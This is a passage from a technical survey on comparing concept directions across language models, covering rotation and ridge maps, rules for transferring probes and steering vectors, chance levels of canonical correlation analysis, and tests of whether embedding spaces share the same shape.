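This overfitting carries over to the concept directions if researchers build them from the same texts. Each rotated state has an average overlap of $s$ with its partner, while the overlaps between different texts cancel out, so the cosine between the two concept directions is also about $s$. With ten texts per dimension, two unrelated models 4,096 wide would show a cosine of 0.27, about seventeen times the 0.016 expected of random directions. If the concept directions come from other texts, the expected size drops to 0.016. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts. A rotation fitted to that many texts of pure noise at width 4,096 would give an $s$ of about 0.46. But they measured the concepts on separate texts, so this overfitting could not inflate their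 results.

Real hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, so a rotation overfits them less than the table suggests. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations between language models on the vectors of 6,000 words and found an in-sample fit of 0.77 in late layers. When they shuffled the words in one model, the fit fell to 0.40. Noise spread evenly across 4,096 dimensions would have given about 0.65. Shuffling is the better baseline because it keeps each model's variances and removes only the pairing of words between models.

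### Directions that the texts leave undetermined

When there are fewer texts than dimensions, the centred hidden states span at most $n-1$ dimensions, so $C$ has at most $n-1$ singular values above zero. The remaining columns of $U$ and $V$ are arbitrary, because any rotation of the unused directions among themselves fits the texts equally well. The software returns whichever rotation its algorithm produces.

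In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to judge the same factual claims in English and seven other languages, and found that the models did best in English. To narrow the gap, they shifted and rotated each model's hidden states for the other languages towards its own states for English. They fitted the rotations on 750 claims, in models whose hidden states have between 3,072 and 8,192 dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the rotations that fit the claims equally well form a family with about 5.6 million free parameters.

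In the two models they checked, choosing a different optimal rotation changed the AUROC by less than 0.001. About 99 per cent of the squared length of a new claim's centred state lay within the span of the fitted claims. But the new claims came from the same 18 sentence templates as the fitted ones. A direction for sadness, extracted from stories, could lie largely outside the span of 750 statements about capitals and borders.

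Suppose a share $q$ of the direction's squared length lies inside the span, and the two models agree perfectly. The software's rotation sends the rest of the direction somewhere arbitrary, so the expected cosine is about $q$. If researchers drop the part outside the span before comparing, the cosine is $\sqrt q$. For $q=0.5$, these values are 0.5 and 0.71 instead of 1, so both understate the agreement. Researchers can compute $q$ from the paired inputs and the concept direction alone, and should report it.

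The arbitrary part also makes a rotation look more random than necessary. In Llama-3B, the software's default rotations were on average 76.5 from the identity matrix, close to the 78.4 expected of a random rotation. Ahmad and colleagues chose equally good rotations that were as close to the identity as possible, and these had an average distance of only 38.7. McCann's similar measurement is less prone to this problem because it used tens of thousands of tokens in a space of 512 dimensions. But a rotation fitted to pure noise would look random too, so the randomness shows only that the copies' coordinates are unrelated. The evidence that they share features has to come from the tests after rotation.

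### The ridge map and its limit

A ridge map may stretch, shrink and shear as well as rotate. It is the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert XW^{\top}-Y\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty on large coefficients. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W=C\,(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

When $\lambda$ is small, the inverse undoes the unequal variances of model A, and $W$ is close to ordinary least squares. When $\lambda$ is much larger than every eigenvalue of $X^{\top}X$, the inverse is approximately $I/\lambda$, which leaves

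$$W\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\,C=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

A heavily penalised ridge map is thus the cross-covariance matrix $C$, scaled down. The Procrustes map is the same matrix with every singular value set to 1. Equivalently, $C=(UV^{\top})(V\Sigma V^{\top})$, so $C$ applies a stretch and then the Procrustes rotation.

The stretch can matter a lot. In the four-text example, ridge with no penalty recovers the quarter-turn exactly and sends (1, 1) to (−1, 1). With a very heavy penalty, it sends (1, 1) in the direction of (−8, 2), whose cosine with the correct answer is 0.86. Heavy regularisation pulls only the rotational part of the ridge map towards the rotation, although Murphy and Brostow write this without that qualification. When Murphy and Brostow mapped vectors between language models and image classifiers, cross-validation selected penalties so heavy that raising them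 to infinity hardly changed the result, so their best linear map was close to the bare cross-covariance.

### How ridge creates agreement

Suppose a map passes only $k$ directions, all with equal gain, and sends everything else to zero. Two unrelated vectors then come out as two random vectors in a space of $k$ dimensions. By the same argument that gives $1/\sqrt d$ in the full space, their root-mean-square cosine is

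$$\frac{1}{\sqrt k}.$$

The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.25 in a space of $k=16$ dimensions, compared with 0.016 in the full space of a model 4,096 wide. In the 16-dimensional space, one random pair in twenty would have a cosine above 0.48 or below −0.48.

The same thing happens when separate ridge maps take vectors from two models into a third model's space, if the outputs of both maps lie in the same $k$ directions. If the second vector is instead the reference model's own unmapped vector, the cosine has typical size $\sqrt{p/k}$, where $p$ is the share of that vector's squared length that lies in those directions. This share can be large, because concept directions from real models tend to lie in the directions with the most variance, which ridge maps also shrink least.

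A heavy ridge penalty comes close to keeping only $k$ directions, though the cutoff is never sharp. For example, two models might differ only by a rotation, with variances along their main directions that fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With no penalty and enough texts, ridge finds the rotation, and random vectors stay nearly perpendicular. With a very heavy penalty, the gains fall in proportion to the variances, and two random vectors have a typical cosine of about 0.5 after mapping. The map then makes unrelated concepts look related, even though the two models have the same geometry.

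Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that the effect can be large. They used ridge regression to map differences of means between three models, then repeated this with the source model's concept labels shuffled. In ten of twelve cases, the directions mapped with the real labels had cosines of 0.53 to 0.81 with the target model's own directions, higher than shuffled labels produced. But the 95th percentile for shuffled labels in those cases ranged from 0.12 to 0.66. A value of 0.66 is about what one would expect if the vectors varied equally along only six directions. The hidden states are also concentrated in a few directions, so the ridge penalty may not be the only cause.

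A rotation cannot have this effect on two vectors from the same model, because it preserves the angle between them.

### Choosing the penalty

Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on texts they did not use to fit the map, and the choice depends on how they score the results. Murphy and Brostow chose the value that gave the highest cosine between mapped word vectors and the receiving model's own vectors for the same words. Cosine ignores length, so unlike squared error, it does not penalise a map for shrinking its output. A larger $\lambda$ can also raise the cosine by pushing every mapped vector into the same few directions.

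Suppose a light penalty gives matching words a cosine of 0.50 and mismatched words a typical cosine of 0.05, while a heavy penalty gives 0.65 and 0.40. Maximising the cosine for matching words would select the heavy penalty, although the light one separates matching from mismatched words far better. Choosing the penalty by squared error, or by the gap between matching and mismatched pairs, is safer. Murphy and Brostow also tested their maps by steering with words they had not used for fitting. A rotation fitted on shuffled pairs had no effect in that test, so their main results do not depend on the cosine.

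Researchers who want to measure whether concept directions agree should not use those same directions to choose the ridge penalty. Trying ten penalties and reporting only the highest agreement would inflate the result, even if the map were sound.

### Steering vectors and probes need different maps

Sadeghi and Becker give two rules for carrying a direction from model A to model B. Suppose a ridge map with a constant term predicts B's states from A's, $h_B\approx M_{A\to B}h_A+b$, and a second map, fitted separately, predicts A's states from B's.

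A steering vector $\delta$ is a displacement, something researchers add to a hidden state. If A's state moves from $h_A$ to $h_A+\delta$, the predicted state of B moves by

$$M_{A\to B}(h_A+\delta)+b-(M_{A\to B}h_A+b)=M_{A\to B}\,\delta.$$

So a steering vector goes forward through the map.

A probe $w$ turns a hidden state into a score, $w^{\top}h_A$. To use it on model B, one has to express A's state in terms of B's, which requires the reverse map:

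$$w^{\top}h_A\approx w^{\top}(M_{B\to A}h_B+b')=(M_{B\to A}^{\top}w)^{\top}h_B+\text{constant}.$$

So a probe goes through the transpose of the reverse map. The constant shifts every score equally and does not affect the AUROC.

The two rules can give very different vectors. Suppose B's first coordinate is always ten times A's and their second coordinates are equal. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), because moving A's first coordinate by 1 corresponds to moving B's by 10. The probe (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), because B's first coordinate must be divided by 10 to give the same score. The cosine between the two results is 0.2.

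If the forward map $M$ is invertible and the reverse map is its exact inverse, the rules give the same direction only when $M^{\top}M$ is a multiple of the identity, so $M$ must be a rotation, possibly with uniform scaling. For a rotation $R$, the reverse map is $R^{\top}$, whose transpose is $R$.

A direction carried between models by the wrong rule can lose most or all of its usefulness. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma by the steering rule, the probes kept between −10 and 17 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe, compared with 86 to 91 per cent by the probe rule. When they carried Gemma's steering vectors into the other two models by the probe rule, the vectors had almost no effect or a slightly negative one. By the steering rule, the vectors kept 62 to 81 per cent of the effect of the receiving models' own vectors. Gemma is an extreme case because its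 difference of means barely separates true from false or positive from negative texts, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63, yet still steers the model.

Researchers who use ridge to build a pooled axis have to decide in advance whether the axis is for detection or for steering. A difference of means is a displacement between two averages, so it should go through the forward map. The weights of a trained classifier are a probe and should go through the reverse map. Averaging directions carried by different rules would mix displacements with probes. Murphy and Brostow's word vectors have features of both. They come from the gradients of a model's outputs, so they change with the coordinate system as probes do, but Murphy and Brostow add them to hidden states as steering vectors. With a rotation, both rules give the same result.

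Even when the rule is right, the map may not preserve the length of a steering vector. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) carried a safety direction from language models into image generators, using maps fitted only on harmless prompts. Such a map may rescale an unfamiliar direction arbitrarily, so they kept only the direction of the mapped vector and set its length from the typical lengths of hidden states in the two models. They also considered a small neural network as the map. The steering rule does not hold exactly for a nonlinear map, because the effect of a displacement depends on its starting point.

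### What speaks for each map

The best argument for a rotation is that it preserves the geometry within each model. If the honesty and politeness directions are at right angles in model A, they stay that way after the map, apart from anything lost when the models' widths differ. Any agreement with model B then has to come from how the two models line up. A rotation also needs no regularization penalty, and it gives the same vector for detection and steering.

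Murphy and Brostow offer a partial explanation of why a rotation might be enough. Most language models normalise the length of a hidden state before each layer processes it. Stretching the space would change those lengths unevenly, and no adjustment of the linear weights could undo this, but a rotation leaves the lengths unchanged. The angles within a model therefore result from what the model computes. This argument applies to one model at a time, so it does not imply that two models trained separately should have the same angles. A rotation fits two models perfectly only if the inner products among the paired vectors are the same in both models, up to scale.

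Ridge can correct for differences that a rotation leaves in place. In a steering test, Murphy and Brostow compared the side effects of mapped vectors on other words with those of the receiving model's own vectors. In late layers, the rank correlation was 0.72 for a rotation and 0.78 for ridge. They then rescaled each model's main directions towards equal variance, rotated, and restored the receiving model's variances. This brought the correlation to 0.77, so most of ridge's advantage in this test came from adjusting the variances. Researchers can make that adjustment separately, using each model's own covariance, but the combined map is no longer a pure rotation and needs the two transfer rules.

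Ridge also maps directions that the paired inputs don't cover to zero, which is a sensible default. With few texts, however, the fitted map depends heavily on the penalty. Ahmad and colleagues report that an unconstrained linear map fitted to their 750 claims made the models' judgements worse than leaving the hidden states alone, while the rotation improved them. They conclude that the method works because the map is restricted to rotations. But with fewer claims than dimensions, an unpenalised map can fit every claim exactly, including the noise, so the comparison provides little evidence about how a ridge map with a well-chosen penalty would perform.

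The choice between rotation and ridge often matters little for detection. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, probes transferred by rotation did about as well as those transferred by ridge in ten of twelve cases, and clearly worse in the two that transferred sentiment into Gemma. Ridge is a reasonable choice for building a detector when there are enough texts to set the penalty. A rotation is the better starting point for testing whether models share a concept direction, because it is less flexible and so less able to create agreement by itself. If the agreement appears only with ridge, researchers should apply the same map to directions for non-matching concepts and check that their cosines are much lower.

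## Canonical correlation methods and correlations that are high by construction

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a direction in each model so that the two models' scores along these directions correlate as strongly as possible. Because it searches every direction in both models, it finds high correlations even in unrelated data. A CCA correlation of 0.6 or 0.8 may therefore be no evidence that two models agree.

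### How CCA works

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the centred hidden states of models A and B on $n$ prompts, with widths $d_A$ and $d_B$. The covariance matrices are $\Sigma_A = X^\top X/n$ and $\Sigma_B = Y^\top Y/n$, and the cross-covariance is $\Sigma_{AB} = X^\top Y/n$. CCA has three steps.

1. Whiten each space by multiplying its hidden states by $\Sigma_A^{-1/2}$ or $\Sigma_B^{-1/2}$. Every direction then has a variance of 1.
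2. Take the singular value decomposition of the cross-correlation matrix, $\Sigma_A^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{AB}\,\Sigma_B^{-1/2} = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\rho_1,\rho_2,\dots)\,V^\top$.
3. Return to the original coordinates with $a_i = \Sigma_A^{-1/2}u_i$ and $b_i = \Sigma_B^{-1/2}v_i$, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the columns of $U$ and $V$.

The vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the canonical directions, and the $\rho_i$ are the canonical correlations. The first pair has the highest correlation, $\rho_1$, that any pair of directions can reach on these prompts. Each later pair has the highest correlation among pairs whose scores are uncorrelated with those of the earlier pairs.

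The Procrustes map comes from the same decomposition without the whitening, so coordinates with larger variance have more influence on it. Suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 in both models and correlates at 0.8 between them, while the second has a standard deviation of 0.1 and happens to correlate at 0.9. The covariances are 80 and 0.009, so the first coordinate dominates the fit of a rotation. CCA divides by the standard deviations and ranks the second coordinate first, even if it is only noise.

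Kornblith and colleagues point out that CCA gives two networks the same score whether they match only in their strongest directions or only in their weakest. They consider this a flaw because networks trained from different starting values have similar strong directions.

### SVCCA and PWCCA

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, proposed discarding low-variance directions before running CCA. Their method keeps enough of each network's principal components, the directions of greatest variance, to explain 99 per cent of the variance, then runs CCA and averages the canonical correlations. To show why CCA alone is not enough, they imagine comparing a 50-dimensional space with two 200-dimensional ones. Both larger spaces contain the 50 dimensions, but the other 150 are noise in one and useful information in the other. CCA returns 50 correlations of 1 in both cases.

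SVCCA still gives every direction that survives the cut the same weight. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one, called projection-weighted CCA or PWCCA. The weight of the $i$-th correlation is

$$\alpha_i \propto \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|,$$

where $h_i$ is the list of scores $Xa_i$, scaled to length one, and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. Directions that account for more of the network's activity count for more. In a test on synthetic data, Morcos and colleagues mixed shared signal with unshared noise. As the share of noise dimensions grew, the plain average increasingly understated the similarity, while the weighted average barely moved.

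PWCCA's weighting changes only the summary score, so its canonical directions are the same as those of ordinary CCA. It therefore does not provide a better direction to use as a concept axis.

### When correlations must equal 1

Each direction in model A gives a list of $n$ scores, one per prompt. A's possible lists form a $d_A$-dimensional subspace of an $n$-dimensional space, and B's form a $d_B$-dimensional one. CCA measures the angles between these subspaces. If their dimensions add up to more than $n$, they must intersect, just as two planes through the origin in ordinary space always share a line. Any nonzero list in the intersection comes from a direction in A and also from a direction in B, so the scores from those two directions have a correlation of 1.

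If both spaces have full rank and $n < d_A + d_B$, at least $d_A + d_B - n$ canonical correlations equal 1, whatever the data. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016) warn in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* that these correlations carry no information about the true ones. The hidden-state widths of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B add up to 7,680, so with 5,000 prompts at least 2,680 correlations would equal 1 even if one model's hidden states were random numbers.

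PWCCA does not help when there are fewer prompts than dimensions in either model, because all the correlations are then 1, and so is any weighted average of them. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that a similarity score that does not change under invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs.

### The chance level with enough prompts

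Having more prompts than $d_A + d_B$ removes the forced correlations of 1, but the top correlation can still be high. Let $c_A = d_A/n$ and $c_B = d_B/n$, with $c_A + c_B < 1$. For large unrelated datasets, the largest squared canonical correlation approaches

$$\lambda_+ = \left(\sqrt{c_A(1-c_B)} + \sqrt{c_B(1-c_A)}\right)^2.$$

*Canonical Correlation Coefficients of High-Dimensional Normal Vectors* (Bao, Hu and colleagues, 2014) gives an equivalent formula for unequal widths, and *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2026) also covers equal widths. When both ratios equal $c$, the formula reduces to $4c(1-c)$. If researchers first reduce each model to its top principal components, the number of components replaces the width.

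With 100 components per model and 1,000 prompts, $c$ is 0.1. The largest squared correlation is then about 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the top correlation is about 0.6. With 200 components, the top correlation is about 0.8.

| Components per model (1,000 prompts) | Top correlation between unrelated models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.80 |
| 300 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 0.98 |

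Most of this correlation comes from searching for the directions that match best. If we fix one direction in each model beforehand, unrelated scores on 1,000 prompts have a typical correlation of 0.03. If we fix the direction in A but choose the best combination of B's 100 components, the correlation rises to about 0.32. If we choose the best combination in both models, it rises to 0.6. The average of all 100 canonical correlations, which SVCCA reports, would be about 0.27.

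The formula does not depend on how variance is spread across directions, because whitening removes those differences, but it assumes that the prompts are independent. Prompts built from a few templates contain less information than the same number of independent prompts, so the real chance level may be higher than the formula gives.

Song and colleagues simulated two 20-dimensional datasets with 200 samples and three real correlations, of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Although they had ten times as many samples as dimensions (again $c = 0.1$), they could not tell from the sample correlations how many real ones there were. By the formula, unrelated data would reach a correlation of 0.6, which is higher than the weakest real one.

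### The top canonical direction as a concept axis

CCA returns pairs of matched directions, one in each model, so the top pair is a candidate for a shared concept axis. *SCoCCA* (2026) uses a related method for images and text. It builds a bank of concept vectors from canonical projections of the image and text embeddings of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

However, CCA receives no information about which concept the researchers want. If half the prompts are truthful and half deceptive, the top direction may track truthfulness, but it may also track the prompts' length, language or topic. Reporting that direction's correlation as evidence of agreement would also be circular, because CCA selects the direction with the highest correlation.

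The estimated direction can be badly wrong even when a real correlation exists. For data with one real correlation, Bykhovskaya and Gorin derived the angle between the estimated and true canonical scores on the same prompts. For 100 components and 1,000 prompts, their formulas give these values.

| True correlation | Top sample correlation | Angle between estimated and true scores |
|---|---|---|
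| 0.3 | 0.60 | near 90° |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 53° |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 36° |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 27° |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 15° |

When the true correlation is below 0.33, the top sample correlation is the same as for unrelated data. Bykhovskaya and Gorin expect the estimated scores to be almost perpendicular to the true ones in that case, but they have not proved it.

The error can be far larger in the model's own hidden-state space. Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and the true canonical direction is (1, 0). After whitening, CCA estimates (0.8, 0.6), which is 37 degrees off. Undoing the whitening divides each entry by its coordinate's standard deviation and gives (0.8, 60). The estimated scores still correlate at 0.8 with the true ones, but the cosine between the two directions is only 0.01. Adding this vector to the hidden states would move them almost entirely along the second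 coordinate, where they barely vary.

This happens because a canonical direction is a probe, and a probe can have large weights on coordinates that hardly vary. The corresponding steering vector is $\Sigma_A a_1$, the average change in the hidden state when the score rises by 1. In the example, this vector is (0.8, 0.006), and its cosine with the correct answer is almost 1. Researchers who want to steer with a canonical direction should therefore convert it to the steering vector first.

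Canonical directions have no fixed sign, because reversing both directions in a pair leaves their correlation unchanged. Kessler and Levina (2023), in *Computational Inference for Directions in Canonical Correlation Analysis*, note that directions with similar correlations can also swap places or rotate into one another when the sample changes. The top direction from one set of prompts may therefore rank second or third in another.

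### Sycophancy in 23 models

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used CCA to compare how 23 language models represent sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's stated beliefs. In each model, a classifier selected 42 to 101 internal units that distinguished sycophantic answers from others. They reduced these units to the principal components explaining 90 per cent of their variance and ran CCA on every pair of models. The average top correlation was 0.94 for the units' activations and 0.97 for their contributions to the layer's output. For randomly chosen units, the averages were 0.37 and 0.32.

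The number of components cannot explain the high correlations between activations. No model needed more than 22 components, and the sycophancy dataset contains about 6,700 answers, so the formula gives a chance level of about 0.11.

A more serious problem is that the classifier selected the units in every model because they predict the same label. If each model's score correlated at 0.97 with the label and the models had nothing else in common, their scores would still correlate at 0.97², or about 0.94. The result may therefore show only that every model can tell sycophantic answers from others, which is a weaker finding than a shared geometry. Subtracting each class's average before running CCA would remove the label's contribution.

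Random units are also a weak baseline, since nobody selected them for predicting the label. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, show that CCA systematically underestimates similarity when it is computed from only a small sample of neurons. The correlations for a few dozen random units may therefore understate how similar the models are overall.

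### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to use few components and fix their number in advance. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of how vision-language models represent words in different contexts, kept ten components before running CCA. With 1,000 prompts, ten components would lower the chance level to 0.20. A rule based on explained variance, such as SVCCA's 99 per cent, can select different numbers of components in different models, so the chance level can vary between pairs of models.

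The drawback is that principal components capture what varies most within a model, which may not be what the models share. Song and colleagues simulated three correlated signals alongside two stronger unrelated ones, with 30 samples. Keeping five components worked best, because using fewer missed part of the shared signal and using more inflated the correlations. They also prove that adding components never lowers any sample correlation, so trying several numbers of components and reporting the highest correlation is always misleading.

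Regularization adds a multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$, to each covariance before whitening, which stops CCA from magnifying the weakest directions. When $\lambda$ is very large, the whitening has no effect and CCA uses the same decomposition as the Procrustes map. Regularization also requires researchers to choose $\lambda$, and the formula for the chance level no longer applies. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a version of CCA for many datasets, with a small regularization penalty and a permutation test, to decide how many dimensions a model's layers share.

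Sparse CCA, another kind of regularization, gives non-zero weights to only some variables. In *A framework for interpretation and testing of sparse canonical correlations*, Senar, van de Wiel and colleagues (2023) found that the correlation on the fitted data keeps rising as more variables are included, while the held-out correlation falls once irrelevant ones are added. Sparsity also has to suit the data, and it would not suit a concept spread over thousands of coordinates.

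The most direct check is a held-out correlation, found by fitting the directions on some prompts and measuring the correlation on others. On 500 new prompts, unrelated models would have a typical correlation of 0.04, however many components CCA had searched. But setting aside half of 1,000 prompts leaves 500 for fitting, which raises the weakest true correlation that CCA can detect with 100 components from 0.33 to 0.5. The held-out correlation also tends to fall below the true one because the fitted directions are inexact.

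Shuffling one model's prompts and repeating the whole analysis gives a chance level without assuming normally distributed data. Kessler and Levina caution that a simple shuffle produces too many false positives for every correlation after the first. Shuffling also does not test whether a direction is stable. To test that, they refit CCA on resampled data and match the signs and order of the new directions to those from the full data. If the matching is too strict, the directions look more stable than they are.

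### When to use CCA

CCA is a good way to test whether two models contain the same linearly readable information, regardless of how strongly each one represents it. With enough prompts, CCA would find a concept that a rotation could miss because it is prominent in one model and faint in the other.

Canonical correlation also works well for comparing groups of networks under the same conditions, because the chance level is similar for all of them. Morcos and colleagues trained image classifiers on either correct or randomly shuffled labels. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to one another than the networks that had memorised shuffled labels were to one another. Cosine and Euclidean distance did not reveal this difference. When comparing networks of different widths, they used random subsets of 128 filters from each, so that width alone would not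 change the score.

The case for CCA is strongest when a separate test shows that its directions matter. Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to find the directions shared by two image classifiers trained from different starting values. Keeping only the top 25 directions in a layer of 512 units preserved nearly all of the accuracy. *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) also uses canonical projections to align and select representations without further training, and researchers can judge such projections by their task performance. The equivalent test for a concept axis is whether the direction detects the concept in new texts or changes the model's behaviour when added to its hidden states.

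## Checking whether two spaces have the same shape

Unlike canonical correlation analysis, a rotation cannot correct for one space being stretched more in some directions than in others. It therefore works well only if the distances between texts are roughly the same in both models, apart from an overall scale. Translation researchers call this assumption approximate isomorphism. They tested it for years because rotations that translated well between English and Spanish seemed to fail between English and Finnish. Many of those failures turned out to be caused by the methods used to find the rotation rather than by differences in the shapes of the spaces.

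The term "isomorphic" is used loosely. Sannigrahi and Read (2022), in *Isomorphic Cross-lingual Embeddings for Low-Resource Languages*, call two spaces isomorphic if an invertible linear map connects them, but such a map can stretch distances. A rotation can match the spaces exactly only if the distances between corresponding points are equal.

### Nearest-neighbour graphs and their eigenvalues

In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tested the assumption with nearest-neighbour graphs, which link each word to the word closest to it. They took frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, drew a graph for each language and checked whether the two graphs had the same pattern of links. Only 1 of 10 random samples passed. The result refutes exact isomorphism, but it provides little evidence about approximate isomorphism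 because a single word with a different neighbour is usually enough to fail the test.

They therefore also used a graded measure. Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 wherever two words are linked and 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that counts each word's links. The graph's Laplacian is $L = D - A$. With the eigenvalues of the two Laplacians in decreasing order, the measure is

$$\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\lambda_i^{(1)}-\lambda_i^{(2)}\right)^2,$$

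where $k$ is the number of eigenvalues needed to reach 90 per cent of their total, in whichever graph needs fewer. A lower $\Delta$ means more similar graphs. For example, three words linked in a chain have eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, while three words that are all linked to one another have 3, 3 and 0. Both graphs need two eigenvalues, so $\Delta = 0^2 + 2^2 = 4$.

Søgaard and colleagues compared $\Delta$ with the precision of Conneau and colleagues' dictionary-free method. That method trains a network to distinguish mapped vectors from real vectors of the other language, while training the map to make them hard to distinguish. It then fits a rotation to the word pairs that are each other's best match. As an alternative, Søgaard and colleagues fitted the rotation to words with the same spelling in both languages.

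| Language pair | $\Delta$ | Precision at 1, no dictionary (%) | Precision at 1, identical words as seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 2.07 | 81.89 | 82.62 |
| English–Polish | 2.56 | 46.83 | 52.63 |
| English–Turkish | 3.14 | 32.71 | 39.22 |
| English–Hungarian | 3.27 | 45.06 | 46.56 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 3.98 | 29.62 | 24.35 |
| English–Greek | 5.01 | 0.07 | 42.96 |
| English–Estonian | 6.61 | 0.00 | 31.45 |
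| English–Finnish | 7.33 | 0.09 | 28.01 |

Across these eight pairs, $\Delta$ correlates with precision at −0.89 when there is no dictionary and at −0.69 when identical words are used as seeds. The seeds also raised precision from 0.00 to 31.45 per cent for English–Estonian and from 0.09 to 28.01 per cent for English–Finnish, so a useful rotation existed for both pairs and the dictionary-free method had missed it. In roughly one run in ten with other random starting values, that method did about as well on Estonian, Finnish and Greek as on Turkish.

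The training text and the embedding algorithm mattered as much as the language. The team trained English and Spanish vectors on parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents, with 1.1 million sentences from each. Without a dictionary, precision was good when both languages used the same source and close to zero when they used different ones. Precision also fell from 81.89 to 0.00 per cent when the Spanish vectors came from CBOW, an algorithm that predicts a word from its context, and the English ones from skip-gram, which predicts the context from the word. Changing skip-gram's context window size lowered precision by less than one percentage point.

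Using 40 dimensions instead of 300 lowered English–Spanish precision to 50.33 per cent but raised English–Finnish to 15.33 per cent. Søgaard and colleagues suggest that the larger vectors had fitted rare peculiarities of each language. If so, two spaces can have the same overall shape but differ in the details, and a concept direction may depend on those details.

### Two ways a match can mislead

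Søgaard and colleagues point out that two different graphs can have the same eigenvalues. Eigenvalues also don't depend on which word is which, and this is a more serious problem for paired inputs. Suppose model A links "dog" with "cat" and "car" with "lorry", while model B links "dog" with "car" and "cat" with "lorry". Both graphs have eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0, so $\Delta$ is 0, even though the models have no links in common. Translators without a dictionary don't know which words correspond, but researchers who compare language models know which hidden states belong to the same text, so they have no reason to use a measure that discards this information.

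Two spaces can also have similar shapes because they were built from similar text by similar methods. The English and Spanish vectors in the test that reached 81.89 per cent precision were trained on Wikipedia, whose editions cover many of the same topics, using the same algorithm and settings. *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2018) makes the same objection to earlier tests on Wikipedia. Language models from different companies also learn from overlapping web text and have similar architectures. Similar shapes are therefore weak evidence that models trained on different text, or in a different way, would arrange concepts alike.

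However, low precision without a dictionary does not prove that the shapes differ. In *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018) aligned English with English to remove the language difference. When two sets of vectors came from different algorithms, the dictionary-free method matched none of the test words, even if both algorithms were trained on the same text. A rotation fitted to 5,000 known words matched 96.7 to 99.9 per cent of them, so a good rotation existed, but the dictionary-free search got stuck before finding it. Even 99.9 per cent precision does not require equal distances, because the rotation only has to bring each word closer to its partner than to any other word.

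Artetxe and colleagues gave the search a better starting point. For each word, they sorted its similarities to all the other words, and they paired words whose sorted lists looked alike. In English–Italian, the resulting dictionary was only 0.52 per cent correct, but refining it led to a good map in all ten runs. English–Finnish averaged 32.63 per cent, where earlier dictionary-free methods had stayed below 2 per cent. English–Spanish reached 37.33 per cent, so the gap between the two pairs was only about 5 points, compared with 82 in the study by Søgaard and colleagues. The Finnish and Spanish vectors came from different kinds of text, so the 5-point gap does not isolate the effect of language either.

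### Language differences, undertraining and separate training

Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, asked whether the mismatch comes from the languages or from training their vectors separately. Using texts paired with their translations, they compared two methods. They either trained each language's vectors separately and mapped them afterwards, or trained both languages together, using each word to predict the context of its translation as well as its own. For Finnish and English, joint training lowered $\Delta$ from 115.9 to 28.9 and raised precision from 26.3 to 65.2 per cent. (These values of $\Delta$ come from graphs of 10,000 words and are not comparable with the table above.) For Spanish and English, precision rose only from 65.4 to 68.7 per cent.

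Finnish and English can therefore have vectors of similar shape. But joint training moves translations closer together, so part of the similarity comes from the training objective rather than the languages. Joint training also relied on known word alignments, while the mapping method had no dictionary. Ormazabal and colleagues warn against reading the result as a ranking of the two methods. Researchers who pool concept directions usually can't use joint training anyway, because they work with finished models that companies trained separately.

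Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, proposed that most of the mismatch comes from undertraining. Languages unlike English often have small Wikipedias, so their vectors are poor. To separate the effect of undertraining from that of differences between languages, they aligned English with English, using less text on one side. The match became perfect only when that side had 1 million sentences for frequent words and 5 million for rare ones, more than most small Wikipedias contain.

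They also cut the Spanish Wikipedia down to the size of smaller ones and mapped the resulting vectors to English. They scored the maps by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for a correct first guess, 1/2 for a correct second guess and so on. Cutting the Spanish Wikipedia to the size of the Quechua one lowered the Spanish score from 0.572 to 0.037, below the 0.054 for Quechua. This is strong evidence that too little text can destroy a match between similar languages.

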